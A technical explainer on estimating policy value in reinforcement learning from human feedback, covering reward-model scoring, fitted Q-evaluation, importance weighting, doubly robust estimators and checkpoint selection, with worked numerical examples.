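# Off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning from human feedback: heuristic methods and missing statistical guarantees

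## Evaluating a policy when the reward is learned from human comparisons

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data produced under another. For example, a hospital with records of patients treated under its present dosing rule may want to know how those patients would have fared under a new one. Testing the new rule directly can be slow, expensive or dangerous, whereas the hospital already has the records.

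In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The logging policy produced the recorded data, and the target policy is the one whose performance we want to estimate. In the textbook problem, each record contains a situation, an action and the reward that followed, such as a patient's recovery or a customer's purchase.

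In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and infer a reward from the choices, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Evaluating a policy then relies on an estimated reward, so the result contains errors from both the reward estimate and the evaluation itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and lists uses in robotics, games and image generation. Its best-known use is in training language models, where the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

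### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They built it by removing the last layer of a language model and training the rest to output a number. Finally, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its responses to another 31,000 prompts scored higher. In that stage, the reward model scored the responses and no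 person labeled anything.

Any two labelers who supplied training data agreed about 73% of the time, so a recorded preference is better thought of as one draw from a distribution of opinions than as a fact about the two responses.

The final stage also carries a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, a new policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

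$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which the starting model assigned a probability of 1 in 100, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Training maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is a number that the developers pick. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift away from the starting model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

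### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an unseen reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

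When two options have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. If one reward is higher by log 9, about 2.2, the person chooses that option nine times in ten on average. Maximum likelihood fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula restricts how preferences between different pairs can relate. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model requires them to prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. Real people's preferences need not fit this pattern.

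For ranked lists the corresponding assumption is the Plackett-Luce model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the probability of a full ranking of $K$ responses, best first, as

$$P(y_{(1)} \succ y_{(2)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}.$$

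In the Plackett-Luce ranking model, a person picks a favorite from the whole list with probability proportional to $e^r$, then a favorite from what is left, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treated those as comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that both methods give the right answer when the reward is linear in known features, though the full ranking formula extracts more information from the same data.

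Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the comparison probabilities. The pairwise formula depends only on the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, so the constant cancels. In the ranking formula, it multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by $e^c$, which also cancels. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal the constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless for training but a problem for evaluation, because the constant changes a policy's average reward, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. An average reward of 3.2, for example, has no meaning until the zero point is fixed.

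Researchers handle the reward's unknown additive constant in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward scores so that the labelers' written answers averaged zero. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) assumes a reference action with a reward of zero, which the labeler can choose instead of either of the two on offer. One can also estimate only the difference between two policies on the same prompts, where the constant cancels.

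### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The thing to be estimated is the policy value, the average true reward that the target policy would earn:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ ranges over the prompts of interest and $y$ over the target policy's responses. The true reward $r$ is the human judgment or outcome that developers care about, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Replacing $r$ with the reward model's score $\hat r$ gives the average proxy reward, which takes little computation but can move in the opposite direction from the policy value.

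*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. As N grew, the average score of the chosen response kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. Choosing N by score alone would therefore have led to too large an N.

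Win rate is the probability that a person prefers the target policy's response to that of another named policy. Developers tend to report this measure. For InstructGPT, the main measure was labelers' preferences on prompts held back from training. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate, possibly after an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only sensible evaluation based on comparisons alone. Average reward also requires the Bradley-Terry assumption. If that assumption holds, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, so a difference in policy value is an average of log-odds, whereas win rate is an average of probabilities.

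Those two averages can rank policies in opposite orders. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) gives an example with three possible responses, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. One policy gives the response worth 0 two thirds of the time and the one worth log 9 otherwise, for an average reward of (log 9)/3, or 0.73. A second policy always gives the response worth log 2, or 0.69. Its average reward is lower, yet it wins a comparison with the first policy with probability 50/99. It beats the response worth 0 two times in three and loses to the one worth log 9 nine times in eleven. The large reward gap in that second case counts for less after $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. Bradley-Terry holds exactly in this example, so estimation error does not cause the disagreement.

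A weakness of win rate is that it depends on the opponent. Munos and colleagues describe three raters who each rank three responses consistently, but whose pooled preferences form a cycle. The first response beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first. A policy that always gives the first response therefore looks good against a policy that always gives the second and bad against one that always gives the third. No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce such a cycle.

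### Why every new policy reopens the question

A reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy generated. For InstructGPT, most comparisons involved outputs from the imitation-trained models, and a smaller share involved outputs from models already trained with PPO. Training then changes the policy, so it generates different responses. A reward model that was accurate on the earlier responses may be inaccurate on the new ones, and the original comparisons don't measure how large that error is.

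Collecting more comparisons of the old policy's outputs may not make the reward model accurate on the new policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model too simple to match human judgment everywhere, which they take to be the normal case. The model that best fits the old policy's outputs is then generally not the one that best fits the new policy's, and unlimited data from the old policy will not change that. Munos and colleagues similarly prove that when no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces people's preferences, the best-fitting one depends on which policy supplied the responses. Enough data would solve the problem in principle if the model could represent the true reward exactly and the old policy gave every response some chance, but in real datasets, responses that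 the old policy almost never wrote have almost no labels.

The direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues call this costly and time-consuming, and the labels become outdated at the next round of training. Researchers therefore want to reuse the old comparisons.

### What the evaluator has to work with

How hard the problem is depends on what one can still do besides reading the records.

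Sometimes a policy has to be evaluated from logged data alone. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, consider settings such as healthcare, where deploying a policy just to measure it is expensive. They found existing methods poor at estimating human feedback, which is sparse and may depend on several underlying factors at once. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, study the same problem for language models. They use lists of responses from one model, and people's rankings of them, to estimate how well another model would do without a new human study. They define a policy's value as the probability that the response it puts first in its list is also the one the person likes best. This measures agreement about order, so a model that produces two equally excellent responses would get one half, the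 same as a model that produces two equally bad ones.

With language models the evaluator can usually do more, because generating new responses from the target policy is easy and only the human labels are expensive. The evaluator can estimate the average proxy reward to any desired precision by drawing more responses, but the gap between the proxy and the true reward remains unknown. Access to the model may also be partial. Schweisthal and colleagues consider commercial models that return text through an interface but not the probability of each response, which several standard methods require.

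Robots and other controllers act many times in succession, and each action changes the situation that comes next. The policy value is then the expected sum of rewards over all $H$ steps,

$$v^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$ and $a_h$ the action. Many such systems use an actor-critic method, in which one component (the actor) improves the policy and another (the critic) estimates the value of the current policy to guide the improvement. Li and colleagues point out that the critic works from experience that earlier policies gathered, so off-policy evaluation happens inside the training loop at every round. The evaluator here has to learn how actions change situations as well as what people prefer, usually from two separate bodies of data, and the target policy may differ from both.

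### What a guarantee can mean

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for several different promises about an estimate:

- An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the datasets that the logging policy might have produced equals the policy value.
- It is consistent if it converges to the policy value as the data grow without limit.
- A finite-sample error bound states how large the error can be, on average or with a given probability, for a given amount of data.
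- A valid 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions.
- A bound on the risk of choosing a worse policy limits the probability that a selection rule replaces the policy in use with one of lower value.

An estimator can have one of these guarantees without the others. Schweisthal and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate can be so noisy that picking the policy with the highest estimate does harm. Consistency concerns the limit of infinite data, and Chen and colleagues note that such results offer limited guidance on how much data a large modern problem needs. Each guarantee also depends on assumptions, often including the Bradley-Terry model itself.

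In 2024, Li and colleagues at Princeton wrote that the methods then used to evaluate policies from preference data "often lack theoretical understandings and rely heavily on heuristics". Heuristics are rules that people follow because they have seemed to work. Their paper gave an error bound for one method. A method can be supported by a theorem and still use settings that nobody derived from it, so the two criticisms need to be checked separately.

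## Estimating performance from the reward model's own scores

The simplest way to estimate a new policy's value is to use the reward model in place of the human judge. Developers hold some prompts back from training, draw a response to each from the new policy, score the responses with the reward model and average the scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r(x_i,y_i),\qquad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

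Estimating a policy's value from the reward model's scores is called the direct method. It is also called the plug-in estimator because it plugs a fitted reward into the definition of policy value. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the most popular methods of off-policy evaluation. In the textbook problem, the reward is fitted by regression on recorded rewards, whereas in RLHF it is fitted to comparisons. The estimate is still off-policy because the reward model scores new responses after being fitted to existing labels.

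### What more prompts can fix

The error of the direct method has two parts:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)-V(\pi)=\underbrace{\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]}_{b(\pi)}.$$

Both expectations are over the prompts of interest and the new policy's responses. The sampling noise comes from using a finite number of prompts. Its typical size, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$. The bias $b(\pi)$ is the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses and does not depend on $n$.

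With 2,000 prompts and scores of standard deviation 1, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.022. If the reward model overrates the new policy's responses by 0.3 on average, the standard error is still 0.022, but an interval of two standard errors around the estimate would almost never contain the policy value. Using 8,000 prompts would halve the standard error to 0.011 but reduce the mean squared error by less than half a percent, from 0.0905 to 0.0901, because nearly all of the mean squared error is squared bias.

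If the errors in individual scores cancel out, the scores can be badly wrong without biasing the performance estimate. The errors are less likely to cancel out after training, because training favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Comparing two policies on the same prompts removes any error they share, including the unknown constant in the reward. The remaining bias is $b(\pi_1)-b(\pi_2)$. If the reward model overrates the old policy by 0.05 and the new one by 0.30, a measured gain of 0.20 is really a loss of 0.05.

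The prompts have to be the same because scores on different prompt sets have no common zero. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three public preference datasets with one reward model in *Rufus-Air*, an account of how Amazon researchers trained an open language model. The rejected responses in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the preferred responses in another averaged −4.23. They warn against using such figures to rank the datasets.

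Drawing many responses to each prompt helps less than the total number of responses suggests. Suppose that the scores have variance 1, half of it between prompts and half between responses to the same prompt. Drawing 32 responses to each of 128 prompts then gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{128}+\frac{0.5}{128\times 32}}\approx 0.063,$$

whereas one response to each of 4,096 prompts would give 0.016.

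### Critics that work from learned rewards

In tasks with many steps, the critic of an actor-critic system can also use the reward model's scores. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is a well-known system of this kind for simulated robots.

The robot first explores without a task reward, seeking unfamiliar situations so that its early behavior varies enough to be worth comparing. A teacher then watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each. The reward model scores every moment, and Lee and colleagues fit it by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each clip's total score.

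As the robot acts, the program stores each step in a replay buffer: the situation $s$, the action $a$, the next situation $s'$ and the reward model's score $\hat r$. The critic is a neural network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy. For each step further into the future, the reward is multiplied by another factor of $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1.

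To update the critic, the program picks stored steps at random, whichever earlier policy produced them. For each one it draws an action $a'$ that the current policy would take in $s'$, and computes the target

$$\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big].$$

It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and this target. The target uses $\bar Q$, a delayed copy of the critic, to keep it from moving too quickly. The target takes the change of situation from the stored step and the next action from the current policy, so old experience can help to evaluate a new policy. The program then changes the actor to favor actions that the critic rates highly, and repeats the cycle.

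The $\alpha$ term is a bonus for varied behavior from the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic. The critic therefore estimates future reward plus this bonus rather than the policy value alone.

The teacher keeps answering questions during training, so the reward model keeps changing and the stored scores go out of date. If the first reward model gave a step 0.2 and the next one gives it 0.7, a critic using the stored score would still learn from 0.2. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which handle changing rewards better but need far more of it. Lee and colleagues instead rescored the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. This relabelling substantially improved performance on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons.

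Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with the latest reward model, but any errors in that model then affect every reward in the buffer. Small errors also add up across time steps. If the reward model overrates every step by 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an otherwise perfect critic overestimates the discounted return by $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$.

In most of the experiments, a simulated teacher answered according to a known true reward, so Lee and colleagues could measure how well the finished policies performed. In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. This is good evidence about the policies but weaker evidence about the critic's estimates, because a critic whose values were all too high by the same amount would lead to the same choices.

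The "true" reward in such tests is itself a hand-written formula. When Lee and colleagues trained a simulated walker on the benchmark's own reward, it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After a person made 200 comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

PPO training for language models also uses a critic, but the critic has a smaller role. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce noise in policy updates, which use freshly generated responses. The off-policy problem in this setting comes mainly from the reward model.

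### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does a similar calculation for one fixed policy and a fixed set of records. Li and colleagues adapted it to human comparisons, using two datasets for each step $h$ of an $H$-step task. One contains $K$ recorded transitions $(s_k,a_k,s'_k)$ from the logging policy. The other contains $K_{\text{HF}}$ human choices, each among two state-action pairs, $z_k^{(1)}$ and $z_k^{(2)}$, and a zero-reward reference pair $z^f$. The algorithm has four parts.

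1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood. For each step, search a class of neural networks $\mathcal G$, writing $z_k^{*}$ for the option that the person chose:

$$\tilde r_h=\arg\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_{k=1}^{K_{\text{HF}}}\Big[g(z_k^{*})-\log\Big(e^{g(z^f)}+e^{g(z_k^{(1)})}+e^{g(z_k^{(2)})}\Big)\Big].$$

2. Normalize it. Subtract the reference pair's score, so that the reference has reward zero:

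$$\hat r_h(s,a)=\tilde r_h(s,a)-\tilde r_h(z^f).$$

3. Regress backwards from the last step. Set $\hat Q_{H+1}=0$. Then for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, search a second class of networks $\mathcal F$ for the function that best predicts the reward at this step plus the estimated value of what follows:

$$\hat Q_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(s_k,a_k)-\hat r_h(s_k,a_k)-\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s'_k)\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s'_k,a')\Big)^2.$$

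4. Average at the start. Draw starting situations $s_1$, weight the actions by the target policy's probabilities, and average:

$$\hat v^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s_1}\Big[\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid s_1)\,\hat Q_1(s_1,a)\Big].$$

Suppose a treatment has two visits. At the second visit, patients in poor health can receive a drug with a fitted reward of 0.8 or one with a fitted reward of 0.2, and the target policy gives the first drug 75% of the time. The value of being in poor health at the second visit is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Suppose the corresponding value for patients in good health is 0.25, because they need less from the second visit.

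Suppose two similar patients received the same drug at the first visit, with a fitted reward of 0.3. At the second visit, one was in poor health and the other in good health. Their regression targets are 0.95 and 0.55, so the fitted value of giving that drug first is the average, 0.75. The calculation does not use how often the doctors in the records chose each drug at the second visit. But if they almost never chose the first one, its score of 0.8 may be based on few comparisons.

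The procedure reduces to the direct method when there is only one step, because nothing follows the first action. Over several steps, the regression adds its own errors.

Li and colleagues present their error bound for this algorithm as theoretical support for systems such as PEBBLE. But PEBBLE differs from the algorithm in important ways that the proof does not cover. Its critic evaluates a policy that keeps changing, its reward model learns from whole clips with no zero-reward option, and its target includes the bonus for variety.

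### Repairs and what they assume

Developers can detect or reduce the reward model's bias in several ways. One is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and look for responses they score differently. Sun and colleagues separate this disagreement from ordinary noise in the outcomes by having each model predict a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The variance of the models' average predictions measures uncertainty that more data could reduce, and the average width of their ranges measures noise that more data would not reduce.

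Sun and colleagues then fit a regression that predicts the evaluation error from these two quantities. They tested it on medical datasets that they had converted into decision problems with known rewards, and found that it effectively predicted how accurate an evaluation would be. However, fitting the regression requires held-out records with observed rewards, and comparison data contain only choices.

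Ensembles work if the reward models disagree where they are wrong, but models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If labelers favored long answers regardless of quality, every model in the ensemble may learn to do the same and score them too high.

A related fix subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score, replacing $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda u(x,y)$. Here $u$ might be the spread of the ensemble's scores, and the developers choose $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues use a similar penalty for uncertainty when learning a policy.

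The choice of $\lambda$ can determine which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A has an average score of 1.0 and an average uncertainty of 0.1, while policy B has 1.2 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, A ranks higher (0.9 versus 0.7), but with $\lambda=0.25$, B does (1.075 versus 0.975). The penalty is designed to lower the estimate, so the result is better suited to choosing a policy cautiously than to reporting how good it is.

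Liu and colleagues explain that when the reward is linear in known features, statistical theory gives a standard error that can serve as $u$. It measures the uncertainty due to limited comparisons, but not the error that arises if those features cannot represent what people want.

Another approach is to watch for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model and stop training when they appear. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping with such a detector gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a higher win rate than a KL penalty did. The experiment used the same version of GPT-4 to judge quality and to identify exploitation, so it doesn't provide a fully independent check.

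Developers can also keep a second reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, for evaluation only. Training never optimizes this evaluator's scores directly, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit its particular mistakes. This assumes that the two models err on different responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, notes that model judges tend to prefer longer responses. If the training reward has the same preference, a separate judge may overrate the same responses.

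Human evaluations measure preferences directly if the raters resemble the people whose judgment matters and see a representative sample of the new policy's responses. But they are expensive, so the samples are often small. With 200 comparisons and a win rate near one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and four language models compared a trained policy with its starting policy, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the people preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting policy in 8.7%, while the models preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the starting policy in 13.3%. The rest were ties. The models preferred the trained policy more often overall, but with ties excluded, it won 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the models'. The paper treats this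 as a diagnostic check because the sample was small and the human raters were not experts.

### How developers choose a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers usually have many, and recent reports show several ways to choose among them.

The experiments in *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) relied on the reward model throughout. Every 25 training steps, the researchers drew 32 responses to each of 128 fixed prompts, averaged the ten highest scores for each prompt, and kept the checkpoint with the best overall average. They used the top ten because they wanted a model that would do well under best-of-N sampling. For the final results, they used different prompts but again reported reward-model scores.

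The fresh prompts matter because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent standard errors of 0.022, the top score will be about 0.04 too high on average. Fresh prompts remove this effect but not the reward model's bias, so a checkpoint whose score is inflated by that bias can be selected and then still score well in the final results.

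Chang and colleagues also tracked reward-model scores, but used a different judge for the results. In the last stage of training, the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the policy's responses to about 76,000 prompts. Every five steps, it also scored responses to prompts from another collection, Arena-Hard v2. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29, but they give no rule for choosing it in their account of this stage.

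On the same Arena-Hard prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard questions and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher Skywork score would be, although no people took part in the comparison.

The team's less successful runs show why such a check is useful. When they trained on a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also found the reward model unreliable on prompts with complex constraints, and left those out of the final stage.

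For Olmo 3, the developers relied on benchmarks and their own reading of the responses. They started reinforcement learning from two candidates. One had the best average benchmark score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better in a "vibe test", their term for an informal look at how the model behaves. They ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and looked at response length. To break ties, they gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers do not help. They then used a final vibe test to look for problems the benchmarks had missed.

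They had a good reason not to choose by training reward. Runs on a single type of task earned higher rewards than runs on a mixture, but the mixture did as well or better on the benchmarks. These rewards came from automatic checks and a model judge rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons, but in either case the run with the higher reward is not necessarily the better one.

An average over benchmarks can also hide a loss. During the reinforcement learning stage, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model improved from 23.3% to 57.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Whether the later checkpoint is better depends on how much its users care about mathematics and chat.

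Other selection rules deliberately measure something besides average performance. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling 2.0 models, chose the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning by whether at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeded. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure may indicate how much training could improve the model, but it overstates how the model performs when a user asks once. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes selecting checkpoints by average reward on the recent training samples the model was least certain about, for example the most uncertain 3%.

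Researchers can also avoid choosing among checkpoints by fixing the stopping point. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a model that writes weather reports, uses the last checkpoint, from step 163, for all its main comparisons, even where an earlier one scored higher. Three model judges evaluated the checkpoints on 197 weather events. For the 27-billion-parameter model, all three judges scored one training method higher on overall quality at every checkpoint, but the other method scored slightly higher on the accuracy of individual claims at the last checkpoint.

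## Estimating performance by reweighting logged responses

Importance weighting averages the human judgments of logged responses, giving more weight to responses the target policy is more likely to produce than the logging policy was, and less weight to those it is less likely to produce. The direct method instead uses the judgments only to fit the reward model and then relies on the model's scores.

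Suppose that each record contains a prompt $x_i$, a response $y_i$ from the logging policy $\mu$, and a human judgment $z_i$, such as 1 if a rater preferred the response to a competitor's and 0 if not. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

It is unbiased because the logging probability cancels. For any prompt, the average weighted judgment is

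$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average judgment of that response. The right side is the target policy's value on the prompt, and averaging over prompts gives $V(\pi)$.

This argument needs no reward model and no Bradley-Terry assumption. However, the logging policy must have some chance of producing every response that the target policy might produce, since no weight can make up for a response that never appears. The evaluator must also know each response's probability under both policies. The estimate can still be biased if readers choose which texts they rate. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, point out that people who like hateful posts are more likely to read them and to rate them well. Weights based on the text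 alone can't correct for this, but assigning texts to readers at random can.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, which raters compare with a fixed competitor's.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| True win rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reward model's score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
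| Importance weight | 1/7 | 1 | 7 |

The reward model is right about the first two responses and badly wrong about the third, which the logging policy rarely gave. The direct method therefore reports a rise from 0.56 under the logging policy to 0.80 under the target policy. In truth, the value falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Importance weighting gets this right on average:

$$0.7\times\tfrac17\times0.5+0.2\times1\times0.6+0.1\times7\times0.3=0.38.$$

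The price is noise, because most of the estimate depends on the one record in ten that contains the third response. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In a large log, the effective sample size is $n$ divided by the average squared weight. That average is 5.11 here, so the effective sample size is about 20% of $n$. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 0.038. It would be 0.015 if raters instead judged 1,000 new responses from the target policy.

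Estimates from smaller logs are less reliable. The third response is missing from 35% of ten-record logs ($0.9^{10}$), and the estimate then averages 0.19. It averages 0.38 when the third response appears once and 0.57 when it appears twice. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel on average across all possible logs, but someone with only one log is still left with its error.

### Self-normalizing and clipping

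True importance weights average 1, but the weights in a particular log may not. The self-normalized estimator divides by their total instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is a weighted average of the judgments, so it can't fall outside their range. Adding a constant to every reward changes the estimate by that same constant, whereas the ordinary estimate changes by the constant times the average weight. In the example, the standard error with 1,000 records falls from 0.038 to 0.034.

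In exchange, the estimator has a bias, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Self-normalizing also can't supply information missing from the log. Consider a log in which the first response appears eight times and the second twice, with judgments that match the true win rates. The weights add up to 3.14 instead of 10. The ordinary estimate is 0.18 and the self-normalized one is 0.56, because the log contains no evidence about the response that the target policy gives most often.

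Clipping replaces each weight by $\min(w_i,c)$ to limit any one record's influence. With $c=2$, the third response's weight falls from 7 to 2, and the estimate averages 0.23 instead of the true value, 0.38. Its standard error with 1,000 records is only 0.014, so a confidence interval based on it would exclude the true value. With fewer than about 56 records, however, clipping at 2 gives a smaller mean squared error than not clipping, because it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. The best $c$ therefore depends on the size of the log and on rewards that the evaluator doesn't know, and in practice people tend to choose it by rule of thumb.

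With both clipping and self-normalization, the estimate settles at 0.46 in this example. This is too high because the combination shifts weight from the worst response to the better ones. Clipping alone discards weight and so underestimates the value.

### Adding the reward model back

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged judgments to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(z_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

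The second term is an importance-weighted estimate of the reward model's average error on the target policy's responses. In the example, the model errs only on the third response, by −0.6 on average. The correction therefore averages 0.1 × 7 × (−0.6) = −0.42, which brings 0.80 down to 0.38.

Statisticians developed the idea for missing data and medical studies. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied it to one-step decision problems in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the reward model or the weights to be correct. If the reward model is correct, its errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If only the weights are correct, the second term removes the reward model's bias.

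| Estimator | Average or large-sample limit (truth: 0.38) | Standard error with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, with unlimited responses | 0.80 | 0 |
| Importance weighting | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Self-normalized | 0.38 | 0.034 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| Clipped at 2 and self-normalized | 0.46 | 0.024 |
| Doubly robust | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| Fresh judgments of the target policy | 0.38 | 0.015 |

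The doubly robust estimate is noisier here than plain importance weighting, even though a reward model is usually added to reduce noise. Lin and colleagues give a formula for the difference in variance, which implies, roughly, that the reward model helps if its errors are smaller than the rewards. For the third response, the error is 0.6 and the reward is 0.3, so the model adds noise. If the model had scored that response 0.4, the standard error would have fallen to 0.034. Even a perfect reward model would leave it at 0.033, because the weight of 7 magnifies the raters' disagreement.

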